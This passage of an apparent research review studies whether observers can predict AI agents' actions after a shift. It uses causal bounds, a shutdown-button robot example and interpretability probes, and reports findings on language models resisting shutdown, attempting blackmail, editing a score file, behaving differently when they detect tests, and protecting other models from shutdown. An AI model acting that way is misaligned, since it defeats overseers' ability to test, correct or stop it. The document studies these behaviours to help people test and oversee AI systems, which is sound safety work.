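| E | 0 | Neither | Treatment 1 | Treatment 0 |

Types A and D have a blood pressure of 1 anyway, so the drug makes no difference to them and the models have to agree about them. The other types always had a blood pressure of 0 in training, so the AI never saw how they respond at 1. That is why an AI with the true model would choose treatment 1 for the new patients and an AI with the alternative model would choose treatment 0.

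We can't reliably predict the AI's choice from the training patients whose blood pressure was already 1. Treatment 1 helped all of them and treatment 0 helped half, but these patients may differ from the rest in fitness or other hidden ways, and the AI may have beliefs about those differences that we can't infer from its past behaviour.

### The preference gap and Theorem 1

The preference gap between two actions is the expected utility of the first minus that of the second, calculated for the new environment using the agent's own model. Utility runs from 0 to 1, so the gap lies between −1 and 1. An observer who doesn't know the agent's model can't calculate the gap, but can calculate its smallest possible value across all models consistent with the observations. If that value is above 0, the agent will not choose the second action.

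An agent is weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one action, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. With only two actions, these are the same. Weak predictability is enough for a safety guarantee if the observer can rule out the unsafe action.

Theorem 1 covers a shift that fixes one or more variables at known values z. Let c be what the agent observes before it decides, d an action and Y utility. Across all the models that fit the training data, the expected utility of d after the shift has these limits:

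lowest = E[Y | c, z] × P(c, z) / (P(c, z) + 1 − P(z))

highest = (E[Y | c, z] × P(c, z) + 1 − P(z)) / (P(c, z) + 1 − P(z))

All the quantities on the right come from training cases in which the agent took action d:

- P(c, z) is the share of cases in which the agent observed c and the variables had the values z without anybody fixing them.
- E[Y | c, z] is the average utility in those cases.
- 1 − P(z) is the share of cases in which the variables had other values. The data don't show what would have happened in these cases at z, so the lowest value assumes a utility of 0 for all of them and the highest assumes 1.
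- The denominator is the largest share of cases in which the agent could observe c after the shift. It includes all the cases without z because fixing the variables might change what the agent observes.

Bellot and colleagues prove that a grounded agent is weakly predictable in context c if and only if the lowest possible value for one action is above the highest possible value for another. The "only if" part holds because there is always a model that fits the data and reaches both limits at once.

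The medical AI observes nothing before it decides, so the denominator is 1. The table gives percentages of all patients.

| | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Natural blood pressure of 1, and helped | 20% | 40% |
| Natural blood pressure of 1, and not helped | 20% | 0% |
| Natural blood pressure of 0 | 60% | 60% |
| Lowest expected utility at pressure 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Highest expected utility at pressure 1 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

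The gap in favour of treatment 1 is at least 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, and the gap in favour of treatment 0 is at least 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.8. Both limits are negative, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. The alternative model reaches the limit of −0.4 because its expected utility is 0.4 for treatment 1 and 0.8 for treatment 0. The data do exclude some models, since both limits would be −1 without data.

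When the agent observes nothing and utility is either 0 or 1, the condition for ruling out an action simplifies to:

(share of cases with z in which the better action succeeded) + (share of cases with z in which the worse action failed) > 1

Both are shares of all the training cases for that action, so neither can be larger than P(z). If z is equally common under both actions, the observer can therefore rule out an action only if z occurred in more than half of the training cases. A blood pressure of 1 occurred in only 40%, so the observer could not have ruled out a treatment even if treatment 1 had helped every patient with that blood pressure and treatment 0 had helped none. This severely limits safety testing, because the most worrying conditions are usually rare in training.

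### Several training environments

An observer can learn more if the agent is also grounded in environments where an experiment has fixed some of the variables. Theorem 2 gives limits for each environment separately. The observer then takes the highest of the lower limits for one action and the lowest of the upper limits for the other, even if they come from different environments. Bellot and colleagues prove that the limits from such an experiment are never less informative than those from the original environment. They also show that the combined limits are the best possible for two environments whose experiments together fix every variable that the new environment fixes.

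The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the new patients take two drugs, one that sets blood pressure to 1 and one that sets blood sugar to 1. Only 30% of the original patients had both values naturally, too few for the observer to rule out either treatment. The AI has also worked in a trial where every patient took the blood sugar drug, and 70% of them had a blood pressure of 1. In that trial, 60% of the patients given treatment 1 had a blood pressure of 1 and recovered, and 50% of those given treatment 0 had a blood pressure of 1 and didn't recover. These shares add up to 1.10, which is more than 1, so the observer can rule out treatment 0. The AI expects a recovery rate of at least 0.60 with treatment 1 and at most 0.50 with treatment 0.

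If an earlier environment fixed all the same variables at the same values, the new one doesn't differ from it in any way that matters to the agent, so the limits coincide and the observer knows the gap exactly.

### Imperfect agents and learned proxies

Bellot and colleagues also calculate the limits for a medical AI that is only approximately grounded, within a total variation distance of 0.1. They randomly generate probabilities close to the true ones, discard any too far away, and report the smallest gap they find. The limits fall from −0.4 to −0.55 for treatment 1 and from −0.8 to −0.88 for treatment 0.

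A random search can miss the worst case, but here we can calculate it directly. The limit for treatment 1 is the sum of two probabilities minus 1. Each probability can be 0.1 lower in the AI's model, so the exact limit is −0.6. The limit for treatment 0 has the same form, but one of its probabilities is already 0 and can't fall, so the exact limit is −0.9. An observer who wants a guarantee should use these values rather than the sampled ones.

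The agent may also fail to choose the best action when two actions are close in value. If it reliably avoids an action only when another is better by more than some margin λ, the observer has to show that the gap exceeds λ, not just 0.

A more serious problem is that the agent may have learned a proxy for the utility that the observer measures. Suppose the medical AI has its own idea of health, and counts a patient as healthy in at least 90% of the cases where the official measure does. Bellot and colleagues derive these limits:

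- In favour of treatment 1: 0.9 × 0.4 − 1 = −0.64
- In favour of treatment 0: 0.9 × 0.2 − 1 = −0.82

The assumption limits disagreement in only one direction. It still allows the AI to count as healthy every patient the official measure counts as ill, so the observer can no longer be sure that a treatment ever fails by the AI's standards. The limit is now a probability minus 1, so it can never be above 0, even with 100% agreement in the direction the assumption covers.

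To rule out an action, the observer also needs to know how often the proxy agrees that a failure is a failure. If it agrees in at least a share α of successes and a share β of failures, the same reasoning changes the simplified condition to

α × (share with z and success) + β × (share with z and failure) > 1.

This requires knowing the agent's goal, which the observer can't infer from its behaviour alone. But the observer only needs to know how the proxy and the measured utility relate in training, because the limits already allow for any relation between them outside training.

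### Knowledge of the causal structure

Much of the uncertainty comes from possible hidden common causes. Suppose the observer knows that, among patients with the same fitness, no hidden factor affects both blood pressure and the outcome. Patients of a given fitness who already have a blood pressure of 1 then show how others of the same fitness would respond at that pressure.

To see how much this can help, we keep the earlier training percentages and assume that, of the 40% of patients with a blood pressure of 1, half are fit and half are unfit. We also assume that treatment 0 helps 60% of the fit patients and 40% of the unfit ones, while treatment 1 helps everyone in both groups.

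Without the extra knowledge, treatment 0 could help between 20% and 80% of patients after the shift. With it, the success rate must be an average of 60% and 40%, weighted by how many patients are fit. Between 20% and 80% of patients can be fit after the shift, so treatment 0 helps between 44% and 56%. Treatment 1 helps everyone. The lower bound on the gap in favour of treatment 1 therefore rises from −0.4 to 0.44, so the observer can rule out treatment 0.

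Bellot and colleagues prove that this kind of knowledge tightens the limits, but the agent's model has to be consistent with it too. An AI with the alternative model believes that treatment 1 would help none of the patients whose blood pressure was 0 in training. An observer who assumed that fitness explains everything would predict treatment 1, but the AI would choose treatment 0. Bellot and colleagues suggest telling the AI about the structure so that it can update its model, but the observer then has to check that it did. A designer who uses a diagram in this way therefore assumes that the agent's beliefs match it, even if the diagram describes the world perfectly.

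Knowing what affects what also helps. If fixing z can't change what the agent observes, the observer can do the whole calculation separately for each observation, and no longer has to make the pessimistic assumption that every case without z might produce the observation c.

### Shifts that nobody has specified

Sometimes the agent learns that something will change but not how. A hospital might tell the medical AI that the next patients' blood pressure will follow a different pattern, without saying what the pattern is. Theorem 3 states that the observer then cannot rule out any action, whatever the training data.

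For example, the AI might believe that every patient will have the opposite blood pressure from the one they would have had in training. It has never seen any of these patients at that pressure, so everything it has observed is consistent with believing that treatment 1 would help all of them and treatment 0 none, or the reverse. The gap between the two treatments can therefore be anything from −1 to 1.

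Theorem 4 covers shifts that change the distribution of a variable the agent observes, when both the observer and the agent know the new distribution. Suppose the AI sees blood pressure before it decides. The new patients are older, so 90% of them have a blood pressure of 1, instead of 40%. For those patients, the limit in favour of treatment 1 is 1 − 1.4/0.9, or about −0.56, and the limit in favour of treatment 0 is −1. If the share rose to 100%, the limits would be −0.4 and −0.8, the same as when a drug fixes the pressure.

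These limits are not always the best possible, so an action that they leave open may still be one that the agent would never choose. (Anyone who wants to use Theorem 4 should take the formula from the paper's appendix. The version in the main text has a sign error and doesn't give the published figures.)

### What the agent believes about fairness and harm

An observer may also want to know whether an agent believes that its decisions are unfair or harmful. Bellot and colleagues use counterfactuals to define both unfairness and harm. Their fairness gap is the expected utility of a decision for a person if they had belonged to another group, minus its expected utility for them as they are. An agent "intends" to be fair if it believes that this gap is always 0.

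Theorem 5 states that an observer can learn almost nothing about this gap from the agent's behaviour. If a decision yields an average utility of 0.7 for one group, the agent may believe that the same people would have got anything from 0 to 1 in the other group, so the gap lies between −0.7 and 0.3. The range always has a width of 1 and contains 0, so the observer can never show that the agent believes its decisions are unfair, or that it believes they are nearly fair. Behaviour does narrow the range if fairness is instead defined by comparing the average results of assigning people to each group with everything else held fixed.

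The harm of a decision, compared with a default decision, is the probability that the default would have succeeded where the decision fails. Theorem 6 is meant to give limits on the agent's belief about this probability, but the published formula appears to be wrong. If both decisions always succeed, nobody is harmed, yet the formula gives a harm of 1. From the definition, the limits should be:

- At least the default's success rate minus the decision's success rate, or 0 if that is negative
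- At most the default's success rate or the decision's failure rate, whichever is smaller

For treatment 1 in the original environment, with treatment 0 as the default, this gives a range from 0 to 0.4. The AI may believe anything from treatment 1 harming nobody to it harming every patient whom treatment 0 would have helped. In the true model, treatment 1 harms only type C patients, who make up 20% of the total. The AI can therefore know exactly how often each treatment succeeds and still differ greatly from the true model about whom treatment 1 harms.

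### A procedure for predicting the next action

An observer can use these results as follows:

1. List the agent's actions, the utility it is supposed to maximise, and exactly what will be different in the new environment. If nobody can say how a variable will change, stop, because the observer can't rule out anything.
2. For each action, record how often the new conditions already occurred in training and what utility followed. This includes the unsafe action.
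3. Calculate the lowest and highest expected utility of each action. If the agent knows several environments, use the best limits from any of them.
4. Rule out every action whose highest value is below another action's lowest value.
5. Repeat the calculation with allowances for mistaken beliefs, a learned proxy and a limited amount of data.
6. If the unsafe action is still possible, observe the agent in an environment closer to the new one, or look for causal knowledge that the agent shares.

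A coffee robot works in a test building where a supervisor is present on 80% of days. All numbers in this example are invented. If the supervisor notices that the robot has disabled its shutdown button, she cancels the delivery. The robot gets a reward of 1 for a delivery that isn't cancelled and 0 otherwise, and it decides whether to disable the button before it knows whether she is in. The tester has made the robot try both disabling the button and leaving it alone many times. The table shows the results as percentages of the days on which the robot took each action.

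| | Leaves the button alone | Disables the button |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor in, delivery counts | 72% | 20% |
| Supervisor in, delivery doesn't count | 8% | 60% |
| Supervisor away, delivery counts | 14% | 19% |
| Supervisor away, delivery doesn't count | 6% | 1% |

In the new building, a supervisor will be present every day, and somebody tells the robot this. Leaving the button alone is worth at least 0.72. Disabling it is worth at most 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.40, which assumes that every delivery on the days without the supervisor would have counted even if she had been there. The gap is at least 0.32, so a grounded robot that maximises this utility will not disable the button. The tester can predict this without knowing how the robot represents the supervisor, the button or shutdown.

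The conclusion also survives some errors in the assumptions:

- If the robot's probabilities may be wrong by up to δ in total variation distance, the gap is at least 0.32 − 2δ. The tester can still rule out disabling the button as long as δ is below 0.16.
- If the robot has learned a proxy that agrees with at least 90% of successes and 90% of failures, the gap is at least 0.9 × 0.72 + 0.9 × 0.60 − 1 = 0.188.
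- If the robot reliably avoids an action only when another is better by more than λ, the conclusion holds for any λ below 0.32.

Bellot and colleagues assume that the observer knows the training probabilities exactly, but a tester has to estimate them, so the amount of data matters too. With 100 independent days for each action, the estimated gap of 0.32 has a standard error of about 0.07, so it is still well above 0 after the tester subtracts two standard errors. With only ten days for each action, the standard error is about 0.21, and the tester can't rule out sabotage with the same confidence.

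Now suppose the new building has no supervisor. The supervisor was away on only 20% of days in the test, so the value of leaving the button alone could be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.94, and the value of disabling it anywhere from 0.19 to 0.99. These ranges overlap, so the tester can't rule out either action. The few days without her are more worrying than reassuring, because deliveries counted on 95% of them when the robot disabled the button and on 70% when it didn't. A test can therefore provide a guarantee about the robot's behaviour under supervision that doesn't extend to its behaviour without supervision.

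To find out, the tester could send the supervisor away for a long period and let the robot try both actions. If disabling the button earns more when she is away, the robot will learn this from the test. The tester would then know what the robot will do in the new building, but might have taught it the behaviour that the test was meant to detect. Testing a copy of the robot that nobody will deploy is safer, but the result applies to the original only if the original would learn the same beliefs.

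Data on the unsafe action are the hardest to get for another reason: a robot that always leaves the button alone produces no records of what disabling it does. The tester can't fill this gap by disabling the button by hand, because that shows what happens in the building, not what the robot believes would happen. Grounding connects the two, but a robot that has never tried the action may not be grounded.

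Bellot and colleagues acknowledge other limitations. Their causal models have no feedback loops, so the limits they derive may be unreliable where feedback is important. Their analysis also doesn't use what the agent says about its plans, since an AI system's answers may not match what it later does. An agent trained never to take harmful actions, whatever their expected utility, would need a different analysis.

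The limits also treat every model that fits the data as equally relevant, however strange. The medical AI that expects treatment 1 to fail for every patient whose blood pressure the drug changes counts as much as one with a more ordinary view. Bellot and colleagues contrast this with work by Bengio and colleagues, who give each theory a probability based on the data and derive a probability of harm. That approach can yield a useful prediction where Theorem 1 rules out nothing, but the prediction depends on how plausible the observer considered each theory before seeing the data. A designer deciding whether to deploy a robot may find a probability more useful than a range from 0.19 to 0.99, as long as they remember that it depends partly on assumptions about how the robot generalises. To test those assumptions, the designer needs evidence about the models that trained systems learn.

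## Evidence from trained networks and language-model agents

We knew exactly which variables each coffee robot had because we invented the robots. A trained neural network turns each input into long lists of numbers, called activations, but nobody decides in advance which of these will represent shutdown, the program that scores the agent's work, or whether someone is testing the agent. Researchers can look for such variables by reading the activations, changing them while the network runs, or changing the agent's situation and watching what it does.

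### Reading a variable and altering it

To read a variable, researchers usually build a probe, a simple function that predicts the variable from the activations. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) build a probe that predicts whether a language model is being tested. They use 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt tells the model it is talking to a real user, and the other tells it that it is talking to an AI evaluator. They subtract the activations for the evaluator prompt from those for the user prompt, average the 16 differences, and scale the result to length 1 to get a direction v. The probe's score for a new prompt with activations h is h · v, and a low score predicts that the model is being tested.

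The probe's score is its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random test prompt as more test-like than a random ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. In all six open models examined, the probe scored above 0.7 at the best layer.

A good probe score shows only that the activations carry the information, and activations also carry a great deal that nothing later in the network uses. To test whether the network uses what the probe reads, researchers can steer it by adding a multiple of v to the activations as it runs, or ablate the direction by removing the part of the activations that lies along v, and then check whether the network's behaviour changes.

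The representation that a probe finds may not stand for what researchers think it does. Suppose a coffee robot's network has two activations. The first is 1 when the light in the control room is on, and the second is 1 when the operator reaches for the shutdown button. In training, the light was on exactly when she reached for the button. The robot disables the button whenever the first activation is above 0.5 and ignores the second. A researcher builds a probe for "the operator is reaching" that averages the two activations.

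| Situation | Light | Reaching | Probe | The robot's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, operator not reaching | 0 | 0 | 0 | Leaves the button alone |
| Training, operator reaching | 1 | 1 | 1 | Disables it |
| Operator not reaching, researcher adds 1 to both activations | 1 | 1 | 1 | Disables it |
| Light on, operator not reaching | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | Disables it |
| Light off, operator reaching | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | Leaves the button alone |

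The robot responds to the light. A researcher could mistakenly conclude that it responds to the operator, because the probe is perfectly accurate on the training data and steering along it makes the robot disable the button. Only the tests in the last two rows reveal the mistake, and they require changing the control room rather than the network.

Researchers check whether simpler explanations could account for their probes' results. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) compares probes for evaluation awareness with random directions and with classifiers given only the prompt's length or its special tokens. Steering also needs care because a large change to the activations can break the network. Heidari and colleagues got empty answers from one model at some steering strengths.

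A probe that finds nothing is also only weak evidence that the information is absent. In Nemotron3-49B, one of the six models, the probe for telling tests from ordinary use does no better than chance in most layers when it reads only the last word of the prompt, but it works in the middle layers when it reads the average over all the words.

### Networks that predict well from a strange model

Researchers have argued for years about a network that predicts moves in Othello. Probes can read the positions of the pieces from its activations. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) cites one study that found a causal link between these probes and the network's moves, and another that found only a fragmented model of the game.

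Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, studied a case where the right answer can be looked up. They trained three transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. One learned from shortest routes, one from shortest routes on maps with slightly altered distances, and one from random walks. All three almost always proposed a legal turn. The table compares a probe for the current intersection with stricter tests.

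| Training routes | Probe finds the intersection | Recognises the same place | Tells places apart | Valid routes with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Shortest, altered distances | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |

"Recognises the same place" concerns two routes that reach the same intersection with the same destination ahead. The same continuations are legal after both routes, and a network that always treats them that way scores 1. "Tells places apart" concerns two routes that reach different places. It gives the share of continuations legal after only one of the routes that the network gets right. In the last column, the researchers replace about one in ten of the network's proposed turns with a random legal turn.

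All three networks represent a single intersection as several different ones, and the two trained on shortest routes also represent different intersections as the same one. These are the splitting and merging errors of a bad coarse-graining. The probe alone would have missed them and suggested that all three networks track their location correctly. The errors did no harm on ordinary rides, but they made the routes fail when there were detours. The network trained on random walks had a better map and handled detours much better, which fits Richens and Everitt's link between robustness and causal knowledge.

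Language models made similar errors. In 2024, GPT-4 solved every three-person seating puzzle whose clues allowed only one arrangement, but it scored only 0.21 on recognising when two sets of clues allowed the same arrangements. Current models may do better.

Many different variables may be readable from the same activations, and a probe can't show which of them the network uses. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) make this point in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* and propose testing how a network generalises from very little data. They invent a small dataset in which the answer depends only on the true state of the world, train the network briefly on it, and test it on other inputs. They repeat this with many such datasets. If the network generalises based on the true state, it should give the same answers for inputs that share a state, and often different answers for inputs that don't.

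One of their networks learned to predict the positions of planets almost perfectly from 10 million simulated sequences. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, which Newton's law gives from two masses and the distance between them. When they searched for the formula that best described its answers, they found a different, nonsensical one for each of five samples of solar systems. The same search found Newton's law every time for a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

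A transformer that had learned Othello scored 0.70 for treating the same board alike and 0.62 for treating different boards differently. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning the game had therefore made the network worse at telling boards apart, apparently because it grouped together boards with the same legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained networks to reconstruct the board, the networks often misplaced pieces but still got the set of legal moves right.

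An agent may well also represent a breakdown and an operator's decision to stop it as the same event if its training never made the difference matter, like the robot whose model had only "on" and "off". The taxi, planet and Othello networks are small, and each learned a single task. They show that a network can predict very well with a strange world model, but they don't show that a large language model has one.

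### Concepts that a model is ready to name

Language models' training data discusses shutdown, tests and rewards, so the models almost certainly have these concepts. It is harder to find out whether a concept is active while a model makes a particular decision. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes a tool for this, the Jacobian lens. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives a shorter introduction to it.

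The lens measures how a small change in an activation would change the words that the model produces at that point or later. This effect depends on the text, so they average it over a thousand samples of text. The average for each layer is a matrix J. For an activation h, the lens gives

softmax(W × norm(J × h)),

where W is the model's own final step from activations to words, and norm and softmax rescale the numbers. The result is a score for every word in the vocabulary. The words at the top are those that the activation would, on average, dispose the model to say, even if it says none of them this time.

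Researchers applied the lens to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a fictional scenario where the model works as an email assistant. It encounters an executive's plan to decommission it that day, along with information it could use to blackmail him. While the model reads the decommissioning announcement, the lens's top words include "threat", "survival" and "shutdown". The model is evidently connecting the announcement with itself, but this read-out alone doesn't show that any of these words influenced what the model did next.

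The words "fake" and "fictional" also appeared, and for these the researchers did test the influence. They ablated the directions for a list of words about artificial situations and ran the scenario 180 times with the ablation and 180 times without it:

| | Says the scenario is a test | Attempts blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered model | 71% | 0 of 180 |
| Directions ablated | 3% | 13 of 180 |

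If the ablation made no difference and the runs were independent, all 13 attempts would fall in the ablated runs only about once in 10,000 times. General damage to the network is a possible but weak explanation, because in most ablated runs the model still declined and gave sensible ethical reasons. So the model had a variable for being in a test, and that variable helped keep it from blackmail. Other things did too, or there would have been far more than 13 attempts.

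The lens found a variable for the scorer in a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to exploit supposed biases in reward models, the programs that score answers during training. "Reward" and "bias" ranked near the top of the lens's output just before the model answered, even when the user had only asked for 17 times 23. Neither word appeared in a comparison model without this training, and an older version of the lens missed them both. Because the researchers had trained the objective into the model, the result shows that the lens can find a scorer variable but doesn't establish that ordinary models have one.

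Another case comes from the safety tests of Claude Opus 4.6. The model had to improve a system's performance score, but instead it edited the file that held the score, which nobody had trained it to do. As it typed the false values, the lens showed "manipulation". The behaviour is better evidence here than the read-out, because an agent that edits the file has a path in its world model from its action to the score that bypasses performance. This is a small example of Cohen's proximal model of reward.

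*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a different kind of reward variable. It identifies a small set of "value neurons" and confirms their link to reward by intervening on them. It also identifies "dopamine neurons", which track the difference between expected and actual reward. The value neurons can be used to measure the model's confidence. A network may need such an estimate of success for almost any task, so finding one doesn't show that the model represents the program or person that gives the reward. A designer worried about tampering needs to find a variable that represents that program or person.

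Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example of the lens on an open model, but outsiders can't repeat the experiments on Claude because they have no access to its activations. Gurnee and colleagues describe the lens as approximate and incomplete. It covers only concepts the model can express as a single token, and they warn that a well-practised bad habit might not show up in it. So the model may be taking shutdown into account even when "shutdown" is missing from the lens's output.

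### Whether the model distinguishes tests from ordinary use

The coffee robot's tester could guarantee its behaviour only when a supervisor was in the building. Safety tests of a language model have the same problem if the model can tell a test from ordinary use. Heidari and colleagues cite a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a leading model's alignment because the model so often generated statements that it was being tested.

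*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that 24 of 37 open models did better than chance at sorting conversations into tests and real use. The best model had an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people.

Much of this ability came from recognising layout, since test questions tend to look alike and a model can often identify them that way. When the researchers used real requests in benchmark format and test questions in casual language, the best score fell to 0.622. One model, which had been treating nearly everything in benchmark format as a test, dropped from 0.676 to 0.508. A designer who finds a "test" variable by comparing benchmark questions with ordinary chats may therefore have found a variable for multiple-choice layout.

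Their experiments on behaviour suggest that the designer's division into "test" and "real" may not be the models' own. Across 35 models, the average rate of compliance with a set of harmful requests was:

- 18.0% for the requests as written
- 12.2% if the prompt added that the situation was real
- 13.2% if it added that a grader would assess the response

Both additions made the models more careful. If the models had a single variable for test or real, and behaved better in tests, the second figure would have been higher than the first. Perhaps they respond to something closer to "this answer will have consequences", which is true of both real and graded requests. Telling models that a situation was hypothetical sometimes made them less careful. One model's rate of outright refusal fell from 16.5% to 10.7%, and another complied with 30 percentage points more of the harmful requests.

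The read-outs also poorly predict what a model will say. Heidari and colleagues had another language model judge whether answers to 1,000 prompts from an honesty benchmark showed any awareness of being tested. At least 93.9% of each model's answers showed none. The prompts that the probe scored as most test-like were hardly more likely than others to produce answers that showed awareness, and for most models a random direction predicted those answers about as well as the probe did.

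Yet steering four of the models towards "test" raised their average awareness rating by between 0.2 and 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. The direction can make a model talk about tests, but it doesn't seem to be what normally makes it do so. Steering experiments in general show only what changing a model's activations along a direction can cause, whereas a designer usually wants to know what the model relies on without that intervention. Ablation is better for finding that out, so the 13 blackmail attempts are stronger evidence.

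How a model reads a situation, what it says about it and what it does do not always match. Nayan and colleagues compared their different measures of test awareness across models and found that only one of 15 correlations was significant. This matters to a designer because a model that never mentions tests may still behave differently in them.

### Language models that resist shutdown

In 2025, Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems. Partway through, a message told the model that its next request for a problem would shut it down. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still answered later questions. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

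These models must represent shutdown in some form, because they responded immediately to a message about it. The averaging robot could not have done so unless something very similar had come up in its training. In the models' subjective graphs, a path apparently runs from their actions through shutdown to something that matters to them. The experiment does not establish whether this is the unfinished task, continued operation for its own sake, or something else.

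Palisade added an instruction to allow the shutdown. With the instruction in the user's message, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When Palisade specified that the instruction took priority over literally everything else, Grok 4 resisted in 2% of runs.

According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), models also resisted shutdown more often when Palisade moved the instruction to the system prompt, which holds standing instructions that rank above whatever the user types. That may be why Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* gives different figures for Grok 4, whose resistance rose from 93% to 97% under a stricter instruction. Palisade's best guess is that reinforcement learning teaches some models to put finishing tasks ahead of following instructions.

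Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* investigates whether the models were simply unsure which instruction took priority. The researchers rebuilt the environment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each condition. They counted a run as compliant only if the model went straight on to the request that would shut it down, which is a stricter measure than Palisade's.

| Condition | Compliant runs |
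|---|---|
| No advance warning | 7% |
| The user warns that a shutdown message may come and that the model must comply | 84% |
| The user also makes clear that shutdown comes before every other instruction | 100% |
| The same, and the model learns that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| The request to shut down comes only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three conditions, over 500 runs each. (No failures in 1,000 independent runs is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%.)

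The last row is the most informative about the models' causal graph. The clearer instructions mainly changed the models' goals, whereas moving the shutdown to the end left the task unchanged and removed the path from shutdown to the task, as when the coffee robot has already delivered the coffee. A model with the goal of staying on for its own sake would still have had a reason to resist. None resisted, so shutdown probably mattered through its effect on the task. This is close to Ward and colleagues' behavioural test of intention, with the finished task as the guaranteed outcome. But the user had also asked the model to shut down, and obedience could have outweighed a mild preference for staying on. Google DeepMind accepts that such a preference is possible and considers the environment too noisy to measure it.

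One commenter on the post doesn't find this reassuring, arguing that a model that avoids shutdown because it would interrupt its task is reasoning in the way people have long worried about, and for now just gives more weight to explicit instructions. In a reply, a defender of the analysis distinguishes a model that resists shutdown to finish its current task from one that training has taught to preserve itself in general, and sees no evidence here of the second. The two largely agree about the graph in this experiment, but they disagree about whether a more capable model's graph would contain the same path for nearly every goal, which a single task can't settle.

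The models may also have had a different idea of what the shutdown message was. Google DeepMind had a language model classify Gemini's written reasoning in the runs where it didn't comply. Without the warning, Gemini wondered in 33% of these runs whether the message was part of the real challenge. With the warning, the share rose to 89%. In numbers of runs, this is roughly:

| Runs in which Gemini did not comply | Without the warning | With the warning |
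|---|---|---|
| Wondered whether the message was part of the challenge | 307 | 142 |
| Did not wonder | 623 | 18 |

The warning removed nearly all the non-compliance in which Gemini took the message at face value, but only about half of the rest. In the runs where it still didn't comply, Gemini may have modeled the shutdown message as part of a puzzle, whereas the designer's graph has a real shutdown. Such an agent is no safer around a real shutdown button if it mistakes the button for part of a puzzle. This evidence is only suggestive, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always reliably explain why it acts.

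Later work has done more to change the setting than to explain the resistance. BlueDot Impact's *Shutdown Resistance Revisited* describes a one-week replication and leaves open whether resistance can return after Google DeepMind's clarification. According to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), Palisade saw some resistance in December 2025 from a robot whose instructions allowed the shutdown.

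One result fits less easily with the idea that models resist shutdown only to finish a task. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) covers experiments by researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz in which a model could prevent another model's shutdown. Gemini 3 Flash did so in 99.7% of trials if it had a history of good relations with the other model. The prompts didn't stress finishing any task. In a separate study by Google DeepMind, sabotage for self-preservation almost disappeared once the prompts stopped emphasising goals. A designer whose causal graph contains only the model, its task and its own shutdown would not have predicted the Gemini result, because the graph has no path through another model's shutdown. The graph may be missing a value that the model places on its partner, or a belief that the situation calls for loyalty. We can't tell which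 from the rate alone.

Better experiments would change only the variable being tested. *Existential Indifference* (2026) describes one by Migliarini and colleagues, in which a model decides whether a new system should replace an old one. The model is the old system in one version and the new system in the other. If it invents costs of switching when it is the old system and dismisses the same costs when it is the new one, then its decision depends on which system it is, and an unfinished task could not explain the difference.

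*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) has a very small model choose between "KEEP" and "STOP" in invented shutdown scenarios, and tests whether altering its activations can make it accept shutdown more often without affecting its answers to other questions. The paper explicitly does not treat a preference for "KEEP" as proof of a self-preservation objective. Even if steering makes the model choose "STOP" more often, it might do so by increasing a general tendency to stop things. An experimenter could check this by applying the same steering while the model decides whether to switch off a heater.
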